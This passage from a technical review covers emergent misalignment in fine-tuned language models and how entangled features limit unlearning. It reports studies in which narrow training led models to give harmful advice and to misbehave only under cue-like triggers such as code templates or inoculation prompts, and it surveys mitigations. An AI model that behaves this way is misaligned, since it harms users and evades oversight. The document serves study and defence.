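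Lubana and colleagues warn that a large learning rate can distort useful features so badly that fine-tuning needs almost as much data as training from scratch. That agrees with the extra forgetting Rofin and colleagues found in language models. A reasonable approach is to try several rates and choose the lowest one that passes the tests with conflicting cues.

#### How failure shows

Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to whether retraining has worked. In the box experiment, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on clean images than the only method in the table that made the network ignore the box. A drop in accuracy on the old data is not necessarily a bad sign. On images with the box in its usual place, the successful network scored about 27 percentage points lower than the one given ordinary fine-tuning, because it no longer used the box to find the answer.

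The most informative scores are those for boats on land and for empty water, reported separately. If both stay low while the overall score rises, the network is still using the old association. If the score improves for boats on land but not for empty water, the network has probably learned to treat either the boat itself or the water as evidence of a boat. When the data contain several cues, the groups in which every cue is misleading need a separate score, since the network may drop one cue and rely more on another.

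A flat learning curve is harder to interpret. The boat autoencoder that trained for an extra 100 units on the old data took 8.1 units to recover, and its error on the difference fell by only about 1% in the first 6.6. Someone watching the loss could easily have stopped training too soon. Training a small probe for the difference at regular intervals, or measuring the distance between the average activations for "boat alone" and "water alone", would show whether the distinction was growing before the loss began to fall.

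## Limiting how far a narrow fine-tuning run spreads

Fine-tuning a network on one property can unintentionally change other properties that the network uses together with it. The best-studied case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and gives no warning. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. In a second dataset, users asked for the same code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it showed almost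 no broad misalignment.

In the first dataset, insecure code always comes from an author who seems to be hiding harm. A language model can still represent insecure code without malice, as the second dataset shows, so the two don't form a fully compound feature like the one in the boat network. But when fine-tuning changes how much the model uses one, it also changes how much the model uses the other.

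Even the broad misbehaviour has distinct parts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find ten latents in GPT-4o that strongly control it. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can differ greatly in which behaviours change.

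### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the bundle in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

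Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and extreme sports, and kept the four strongest directions of difference in each domain. These directions defined four subspaces, one per domain, which overlapped at 0.513 on average on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap at about 0.0008. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

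The next step was to add this subspace or project it out, and count misaligned answers. Projecting out a subspace means subtracting the part of a vector that lies in it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Add it to the untouched model's activations | 0.0% rises to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
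| Project it out of the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no projection |
| Project it out of the activations only after fine-tuning | Falls by about a third | Almost no change with a random subspace |

The first result had a major drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training data. Its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score depends on the same judgement of alignment as the main result, so any model that behaves well everywhere will score badly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the projection separated bad advice from a bad character or prevented the model from learning either. The control also has a weakness, because the random subspace had the same number of dimensions but probably carried much less of the model's normal activity.

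Related directions exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found single features that could make up to 62% of answers misaligned, or return misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

### Why the activation and gradient projections differ

Let v be a direction in the persona subspace, and suppose a layer adds Wx to the activations, where W is a weight matrix and x is the layer's internal input. The layer's contribution along v is v·Wx. Small changes in the weights and the input alter this by about

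v·(ΔW)x + v·W(Δx)

Projecting v out of the gradient for W makes the first term zero. The second term remains because training can still alter earlier layers and so change x. The old weights in W already write along v, and a change in x can make them write more strongly. Projecting v out of the activations removes both terms. It also stops the training signal from passing through v, so strengthening the persona through other weights doesn't lower the training loss.

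Nadaf's measurements fit this explanation. In models that were already misaligned, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona subspace, so blocking that part would remove very little. The activation and gradient experiments aren't fully comparable, because the first trained seven types of weight matrix and the second trained two. But each had its own control, and the gradient projection made no difference compared with its control.

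Gradient projection may work, but only with directions that the weight updates actually use. Directions found in the activations can be a poor guide to those.

### Three explanations

The first explanation treats fine-tuning as evidence about the author of the text. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a sum over possible personas p:

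P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

If training raises the probability of a malicious persona for prompts of every kind, its behaviour appears everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious author would add an unrequested vulnerability to an answer half the time and a helpful one would do so once in a thousand. One such example multiplies the odds that the author is malicious rather than helpful by 500. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both authors would supply it, so the example gives almost no evidence of which one is writing.

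Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation, that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. A single change that makes bad answers more likely on every subject also lowers the loss on the narrow data. Confining the change to one subject requires the model to learn more, and training on the narrow data does not reward it for doing so.

In the third explanation, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to superposition. They argue that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens harmful features whose directions overlap with it.

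These explanations may describe the same process at different levels. In the small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, features that often occurred together came to have overlapping directions. If reckless authors in the pretraining text tend to be reckless about many subjects, a network could store its inference about the author as overlap between features. Using that overlap could then be the easiest way to fit the new data.

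### Which predictions separate them

#### The reason for the request

If the overlap depended only on the code, both of the original datasets would spread misalignment equally. Betley and colleagues found that they did not, which favours an inference about the code's author, but this result does not hold everywhere. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the version with a legitimate purpose led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step did push the model towards misaligned answers more strongly when the code had no legitimate purpose, but the difference was only about 7%.

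Narrow fine-tuning can spread to other topics even when the data aren't harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with defensible right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The models' views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same political direction as the answers. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its views the same way, but less. This suggests that the model already connected these opinions and that fine-tuning amplified the connection. The result fits both author inference and overlap, but is harder to explain by a special property of harmful data.

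#### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave less harmful answers to questions that were further from that data. They measured this distance in the original model's activations, before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. There was no such trend when they instead gave the model an evil persona through its prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to such a persona.

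Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and insecure-code training were almost perpendicular, and removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on medical data made it more misaligned.

This is strong evidence against a complete switch of persona and some evidence for overlap. It is still compatible with an inference about the author if P(p | x) depends on the prompt, as the formula allows. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the correlation.

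The near-perpendicular directions could be consistent with Nadaf's shared subspace, which included code, because a model can have a shared representation of reckless speakers that some training runs use much less than others. Nadaf found the subspace by describing a speaker to a model that had not been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues compared directions from models after fine-tuning.

#### More subjects, same amount of bad data

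An inference about the author should grow stronger when the same amount of bad data covers more subjects, because recklessness about everything is stronger evidence of a person's character than recklessness about money alone. Nadaf found this effect with four subjects when measuring the probability of misaligned answers. But the effect reversed when the measure also included the probability of aligned answers, and the judge found no reliable increase in misaligned responses, so the test is weak evidence so far.

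#### Looking for a narrower solution

If broad misalignment is the easy solution, ordinary changes to the training settings should rarely lead to a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate again. None led to clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

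Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the two. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. The rates roughly follow

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate in the training domain, p_out is the rate in another domain, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. To take an invented example, if α = −1 and β = 0.5, unsafe answers in 50% of cases in the training domain go with 16% elsewhere, and 84% goes with 31%.

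Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along one line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned from fine-tuning. The choice of layers to train mattered more. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers reduced the slope β by a median of 0.28 for unsafe behaviour, whereas no change of LoRA rank or weight decay altered it by more than 0.13. (LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on the rank.) For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

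The capacity of the update can also affect how far misalignment spreads. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were trained. They argue that a persona is a useful shortcut when the update has little capacity, and that a larger update can learn the task without it. However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice still caused widespread misalignment, so extra capacity does not always prevent the spread.

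No single experiment is conclusive. The effect of the stated purpose is the best evidence that models infer something about the author, and the effect of distance shows that this inference affects some prompts more than others. The work on training settings helps explain why optimisation uses the existing connection, but is less informative about where that connection came from.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

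Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It blocks unwanted directions while the model learns:

1. Fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and compare its activations with those of the original.
2. Find the main directions of difference with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, and choose those that stand for the unwanted concept.
3. Start again from the original model, and project the chosen directions out of its activations throughout fine-tuning.
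4. Remove the projection before using the model.

On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the PCA version reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5%. The model's score for writing insecure code fell from 93.9% to 84.8%, so it still learned most of the narrow task.

This result is better than that of Nadaf's projection, possibly because a model can write insecure code without a bad persona more easily than it can give reckless advice without one. The method separates the task from the persona in what fine-tuning adds to the model, but leaves the older connection between them in place, because the projection only prevents training from using that connection.

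The type of intervention matters a great deal. Drake and Eberstadt pushed models away from the persona direction while training them on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Nadaf reports that they attribute the rise to the constant push driving the persona component below zero, which gives training something to compensate for. A projection instead sets the component to zero, however strongly the weights write it.

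### Removing a spurious factor without labels

Concept ablation requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP, that tries to find it from the weight update alone. It first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA. For each trained matrix, singular value decomposition then gives the strongest mode of the update, with an output direction u and an input direction v. The method discards the trained model, starts again, and changes each gradient g to

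g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

This prevents the new training run from building up that mode, while any use the original model makes of it remains.

The method assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task spreads its updates over many directions. It also assumes that the original model predicts the factor poorly enough for it to dominate the update. A persona shared by every example could meet these conditions. A simple task might not, because the strongest update direction, which the method blocks, could come from the task itself.

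Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with the published results for concept ablation. They also tested gradient projection with a labelled direction, taken from the difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers.

| Method on the 32-billion-parameter coding model | Misaligned answers | Insecure-code score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder version | 2.4% | 87.3% |
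| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The labelled direction worked at first, but most of the misalignment came back in the second epoch. Together with Nadaf's result, this suggests that a direction found in the activations is a poor choice for constraining the weights. GRASP instead takes its directions from the weight update.

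In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour unchanged. In a third test, fine-tuning on mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit raised the chance of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The financial advice given by the GRASP model scored 0.99 for quality on a five-point scale, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model.

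GRASP blocks the strongest mode of an update, while Sun and Troitskii reduced reliance on shortcuts by keeping the strongest modes and discarding the weak ones. Both can work if the unwanted factor appears in different modes in different datasets. A persona present in every example may dominate an update, while a cue that helps with only some examples may be among the weaker modes. Anyone using either method should therefore inspect the modes first.

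With GRASP, the coding model learned the task almost fully and showed no sign of the persona. But the misalignment tests used general questions, and several other remedies that pass such tests fail when the prompt contains a reminder of the training data.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Adding harmless examples is the simplest remedy. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once three quarters of the examples were bad. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, well below the share at which the behavioural tests detected misalignment.

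Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether adding ordinary helpful conversations to insecure-code training data removes the resulting misalignment or makes it depend on a cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures and asked it general questions. Even when 90% of the training examples contained insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. But when the model was told to write its answers inside a code template, 22.3% were misaligned after training with only 20% insecure code.

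Another dataset contained recipes in which fish dishes were poisoned and all other dishes were safe. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o always responded normally to a message about being bored on a road trip. When the message mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned in ways that went beyond bad recipes.

Mixing in ordinary data therefore trained the models to misbehave only in certain contexts. The ordinary data trained them to behave well in ordinary contexts, but did not train them to stop connecting poisoned fish with general malice. In the boat example, the equivalent data would be pictures with neither boats nor water. The mix lacked counterexamples, such as fish recipes without poison or insecure code with an innocent purpose.

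Even the second kind of example can leave a conditional link. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with a legitimate purpose, and the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the questions as preparation for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed much less of this effect.

### Inoculation prompting

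Inoculation prompting gives the model a different explanation for a behaviour in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before a conversation) that asks for the unwanted property, fine-tune the model on the otherwise unchanged examples, and remove the instruction after training.

Their simplest experiment closely matches the problem of the boats. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both properties. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompts instead told it to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish in normal type.

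Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the property less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. For emergent misalignment, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the fault in the code did not have this effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. Drake and Eberstadt found that inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in their LoRA experiment.

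However, the instruction can become a cue for misaligned behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in this way. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. That instruction openly asks for malice, so misalignment under innocent prompts is more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in inoculated models told to be honest or truth-seeking, though the same prompts did not cause it in the original model.

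Kwon and colleagues compared activations just before the model began its answer and found that prompts were much more likely to bring the behaviour back if they produced a state similar to the one during inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure of text similarity. For capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. The results are correlational, but they suggest that inoculation attaches the bundle to an internal state that many different prompts can produce.

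Training on a model's own responses helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers to trivia questions. The original instruction later produced misalignment in 11.6% of cases when the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, and in 21.6% when they came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced this misalignment but did not eliminate it.

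O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine unwanted behaviour to contexts marked by a new token. They added the token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents that described misbehaviour as occurring only in those contexts. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, misalignment on unrelated tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The model still learned harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation worked better overall, the gains did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to the training ones still increased misalignment when the token was absent.

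Inoculation lets a model learn either writing in Spanish or writing in capitals without the other, even when the two always appear together in the training data. It works because the model already represents the two traits separately and the instruction specifies which one to discount. With misalignment, the same method mostly keeps the bundled traits out of ordinary conversations.

### Retraining on good examples afterwards

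Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. By the end of a longer run, however, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects and left more of the original behaviour in place.

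Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o after the narrow fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions, but it still gave them in 0.41% of cases when prompted with the code template. That rate is far below those after mixing, so retraining may have considerably weakened the connection between the template and misalignment, though it did not eliminate it. The remaining misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

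*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated harmful and good training several times. At first the models seemed to recover almost immediately and then resist further harmful training, largely because the answers differed in length. With lengths matched, the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. If the good examples had separated the narrow behaviour from broad misalignment, another round of narrow training should have changed only the narrow behaviour. The repeated return of broad misalignment suggests that the two were still connected.

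## Removing one part and keeping the rest by unlearning

Unlearning methods train on two sets of examples to try to remove one part of a compound feature, such as water, and keep the other. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents everything the network should keep. The result depends heavily on how much the two parts share, which is easiest to see in a direct linear edit of one layer's activations.

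### What the angle between two directions allows

Let u and v be the unit-length feature directions of A (boats) and B (water), and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. The obvious way to remove B is to project out v. This turns u into u − ρv, whose squared length is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, only 19% of the boat direction's squared length remains, and at ρ = 0.99, only 2%.

A different linear map, P, might send v to zero and leave u exactly as it was. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out what such a map costs. Because P is linear,

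P(u − ρv) = Pu − ρPv = u

This input has length √(1 − ρ²) and the output has length 1, so P must amplify the input by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. If ρ is 1 or −1, u and v lie on the same line and no linear map can keep one and remove the other.

The amplification matters because P also magnifies noise and parts of other features that lie along u − ρv. In the two-dimensional boat network that passes on the difference between boats and water with strength 0.01, the cosine between the two directions is 0.9998, so P would have to amplify some inputs by a factor of about 50.

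Accepting some error reduces the amplification. Let δ be the distance between Pu and u, ε the length of Pv, and K the largest amplification allowed. Samanta and colleagues prove that

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.99 and K = 2, the two errors must add up to at least 0.72, so the edit has to damage A, leave much of B in place, or do some of both.

They also compared several edits in 30 small autoencoders with 16 features, four hidden dimensions and a ReLU on the output. Each feature was independently present 10% of the time. A and B had opposite directions (ρ = −1), so no linear edit of the activations could separate them. In the table, detection of B is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input with B than for one without it, and 0.5 is chance.

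| Edit | Detection of B | Squared error for A | Average squared error for all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE, a standard erasure formula | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's readout to stay silent | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both edits to the activations removed B and more than doubled the error for A. The error for A was then higher than the error of about 0.041 that the network would have had by always outputting zero for A. A accounted for only about a third of the total extra error, because all 16 features shared the four dimensions.

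The last two edits did not affect A because they changed only B's readout. They suppress B, and a suppressed part may be recoverable. Dividing by 17 is also optimal for the loss that Samanta and colleagues used to silence B, provided B's readout was optimal beforehand. A network can therefore be optimal for that loss and still detect B as well as before.

### What LEACE does and does not guarantee

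LEACE stands for "least-squares concept erasure". *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest average change to the activations that reduces their covariance with a concept to zero. The formula first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they have the same variance in every direction. It then removes the direction that varies with the concept and undoes the rescaling:

h → h − W⁻¹aaᵀW(h − μ)

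Here μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix, and a is the unit vector in the direction of the covariance between the whitened activations and the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one whitened direction for a yes-or-no concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection does the same as LEACE if the activations are already whitened and have a mean of zero.

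After LEACE, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This guarantee applies to the data used to compute the edit. It does not cover nonlinear predictors, and the edit may change other features.

In the boats example, suppose a layer already stores A and B on perpendicular axes, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. If LEACE is used to erase B based on the old data, where A and B have a correlation of 0.95, the layer keeps only a single number, A − 0.95B.

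| Picture | Number left after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Boat on water | 0.05 |
| Boat on land | 1.95 |
| Water without a boat | −1.95 |
| Neither | −0.05 |

As expected, this number has no correlation with water on the old data. But a linear probe now recovers less than 10% of the variance in A because the two features were correlated in the data, even though they started on separate axes.

Water is also still easy to find. Each kind of picture has its own number, so a nonlinear readout can identify water every time, and a linear readout can do so among pictures of boats. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes a guarantee over all the data from one within each class of a task. On the new data, where boats and water are independent, a linear probe recovers 47% of the variance in B from the number that the same edit leaves.

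Computing the edit on the new data avoids these problems, since at r = 0 LEACE removes B and leaves A intact. A variant called SPLINCE is meant to protect A by preserving the activations' covariance with a task label. The bound above also applies to SPLINCE on the old boat data, with covariances in place of feature directions, and gives an amplification of almost 20.

### How unlearning methods act on shared features

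Most unlearning methods train the model further to change its weights. Their training objectives differ, so they have different effects on features that the model uses for both the forget set and the retain set.

**Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the forget set while ordinary training lowers it on the retain set:

L = L_retain − λL_forget

If the forget and retain sets both use the same direction, the two loss terms push its weights in opposite ways, and the outcome depends on λ and on how often the retain set uses that direction. Nothing protects knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. The forget loss also has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after the target knowledge is gone. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes some versions that replace the ordinary retain loss with a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities.

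**Representation misdirection**, or RMU, works on the activations z of a chosen layer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes its loss as

L = α_f E‖z_forget − cu‖² + α_r E‖z_retain − z_original‖²

The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards a fixed random direction u with strength c. The second keeps activations on the retain set where they were. The first term replaces the whole activation, so if the forget set consists of boats on water, it overwrites information about both the boats and the water. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction for this lack of selectivity and proposes moving only the dimensions that matter most for the forget set. That would help only when the parts have different directions.

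**Weight-divergence regularisation** trains the network on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values. Its loss doesn't use the forget set. The method erodes any knowledge that training on the retain set doesn't preserve, which may include knowledge that nobody meant to remove. It may also leave B intact if performance on the retain set depends on a direction that A and B share.

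*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first applies an unlearning method, then distils the result by training a randomly initialised network of the same design to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new network doesn't reuse the old weights, which makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn. But it also learns to reproduce the unlearned model's mistakes, so any damage to A that affects those outputs carries over. If the distillation data still show boats and water together, the new network could also form the same compound feature again.

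A more modest goal is to remove only what is unique to the target. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier in which "dinosaur" and "wolf" share some features and each also has features of its own. An earlier method disrupts every feature of the class to be forgotten, which also harms similar classes. MeGU is designed to suppress the unique features and reattach the shared ones to the remaining classes. But in a fully compound feature, B has nothing unique to remove.

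### Making later removal easier

Deciding what to isolate before training starts can prevent much of the sharing. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which examples can change which parts of a network. The network processes every example as usual, but a mask blocks or weakens selected gradients during backpropagation. Knowledge from the chosen examples then collects in a chosen region, which can be deleted later.

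Training can keep apart knowledge that would otherwise overlap. Cloud and colleagues' simplest test of this used an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Encodings learned from only five of the ten digits normally work well for the other five too, so the digits share features. Cloud and colleagues sent gradients from images of 0–4 to the top half of the code and gradients from images of 5–9 to the bottom half, and added a penalty to keep the code sparse. A separate decoder trained on the bottom half could then reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit in 0–4.

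In language models, the isolated region picked up more than the examples routed to it. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a 303-million-parameter model, but tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also aligned with that dimension. They call this absorption, which is different from absorption in sparse autoencoders. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete. When they labelled only some of the stories about forests and trees in a small model's training data, routing those stories to one region and then deleting it removed the topic better than leaving them out of training. But absorption could also cause knowledge of Oregon to be removed when only California was meant to be.

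Deletion can also do a lot of general damage. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small region and then deleted that region. At first the loss rose more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). The damage became selective only after brief retraining on ordinary text and two virology examples, which left the loss 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on virology text. They accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it. They claim only that routing may achieve a better trade-off.

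#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
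- A random 10% of the other articles went through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to do without them.
- The remaining articles updated everything.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed the biology knowledge. At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than one trained without biology articles. It was also worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, although it kept some knowledge of the last three subjects. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

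Unlabelled examples did little harm. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, the weights that remained after deletion learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as they would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues stress that all their models were small and that they measured loss on text rather than what the models could do.

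Masking treats each picture as a whole, though, and 97.5% of the boat pictures in the old data also show water. If all pictures of water updated only a reserved region of the network, that region would also hold nearly everything the network learned about boats. Routing would need either finer labels, such as labels for which parts of a picture show water, or many more pictures of boats on land.

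### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method rather than the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model and kept the rest fixed in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026).

They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They used the masking only to vary how entangled biology was with everything else in each model. They didn't delete the reserved weights or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

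Wybitul and colleagues checked that masking had reduced entanglement by averaging each text's final-layer activations and comparing the averages for biology with those for other subjects. By all three of their measures of separation, more masking meant less entanglement. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, with three models more entangled and three less. Separation between unrelated subjects and biology's neighbours (medicine, chemistry and the environment) also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect that unlabelled biology in the neighbouring articles caused this.

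They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds per setting. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on tokens the model already predicts confidently. The table compares how much the loss on other text had risen by the time each method had raised the loss on biology by 0.4.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | The same for neighbouring subjects |
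|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times | No clear pattern |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Also higher, but within the margin of error |

The result is clearest for gradient ascent, where the models split into the same two groups as in the measures of entanglement. For weight-divergence regularisation, the error ranges overlapped for unrelated subjects as well. Representation misdirection did so little damage overall (about a hundredth as much as weight-divergence regularisation) that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. With this method, the model with 20% masking also broke the pattern by doing about as well as the least entangled models.

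Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One of these is probably where the knowledge is stored. Masking concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which could make it easier to remove even if the activations overlapped just as much. Still, every model saw the same data and went through the same unlearning methods, so neither can explain the result. The result is the most direct evidence so far that a model's structure affects how cleanly one body of knowledge can be removed.

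Biology and history are broad subjects, not two properties on one direction, so the experiment covers parts that overlap but remain distinct. The geometric limit at |ρ| = 1 covers parts that share a single direction.

### Overlap in larger models

The same conflict between neighbouring concepts occurs in image generators. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget an object. For each object, it estimated κ, the share of the object's activations that lie close to those of related concepts. κ was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

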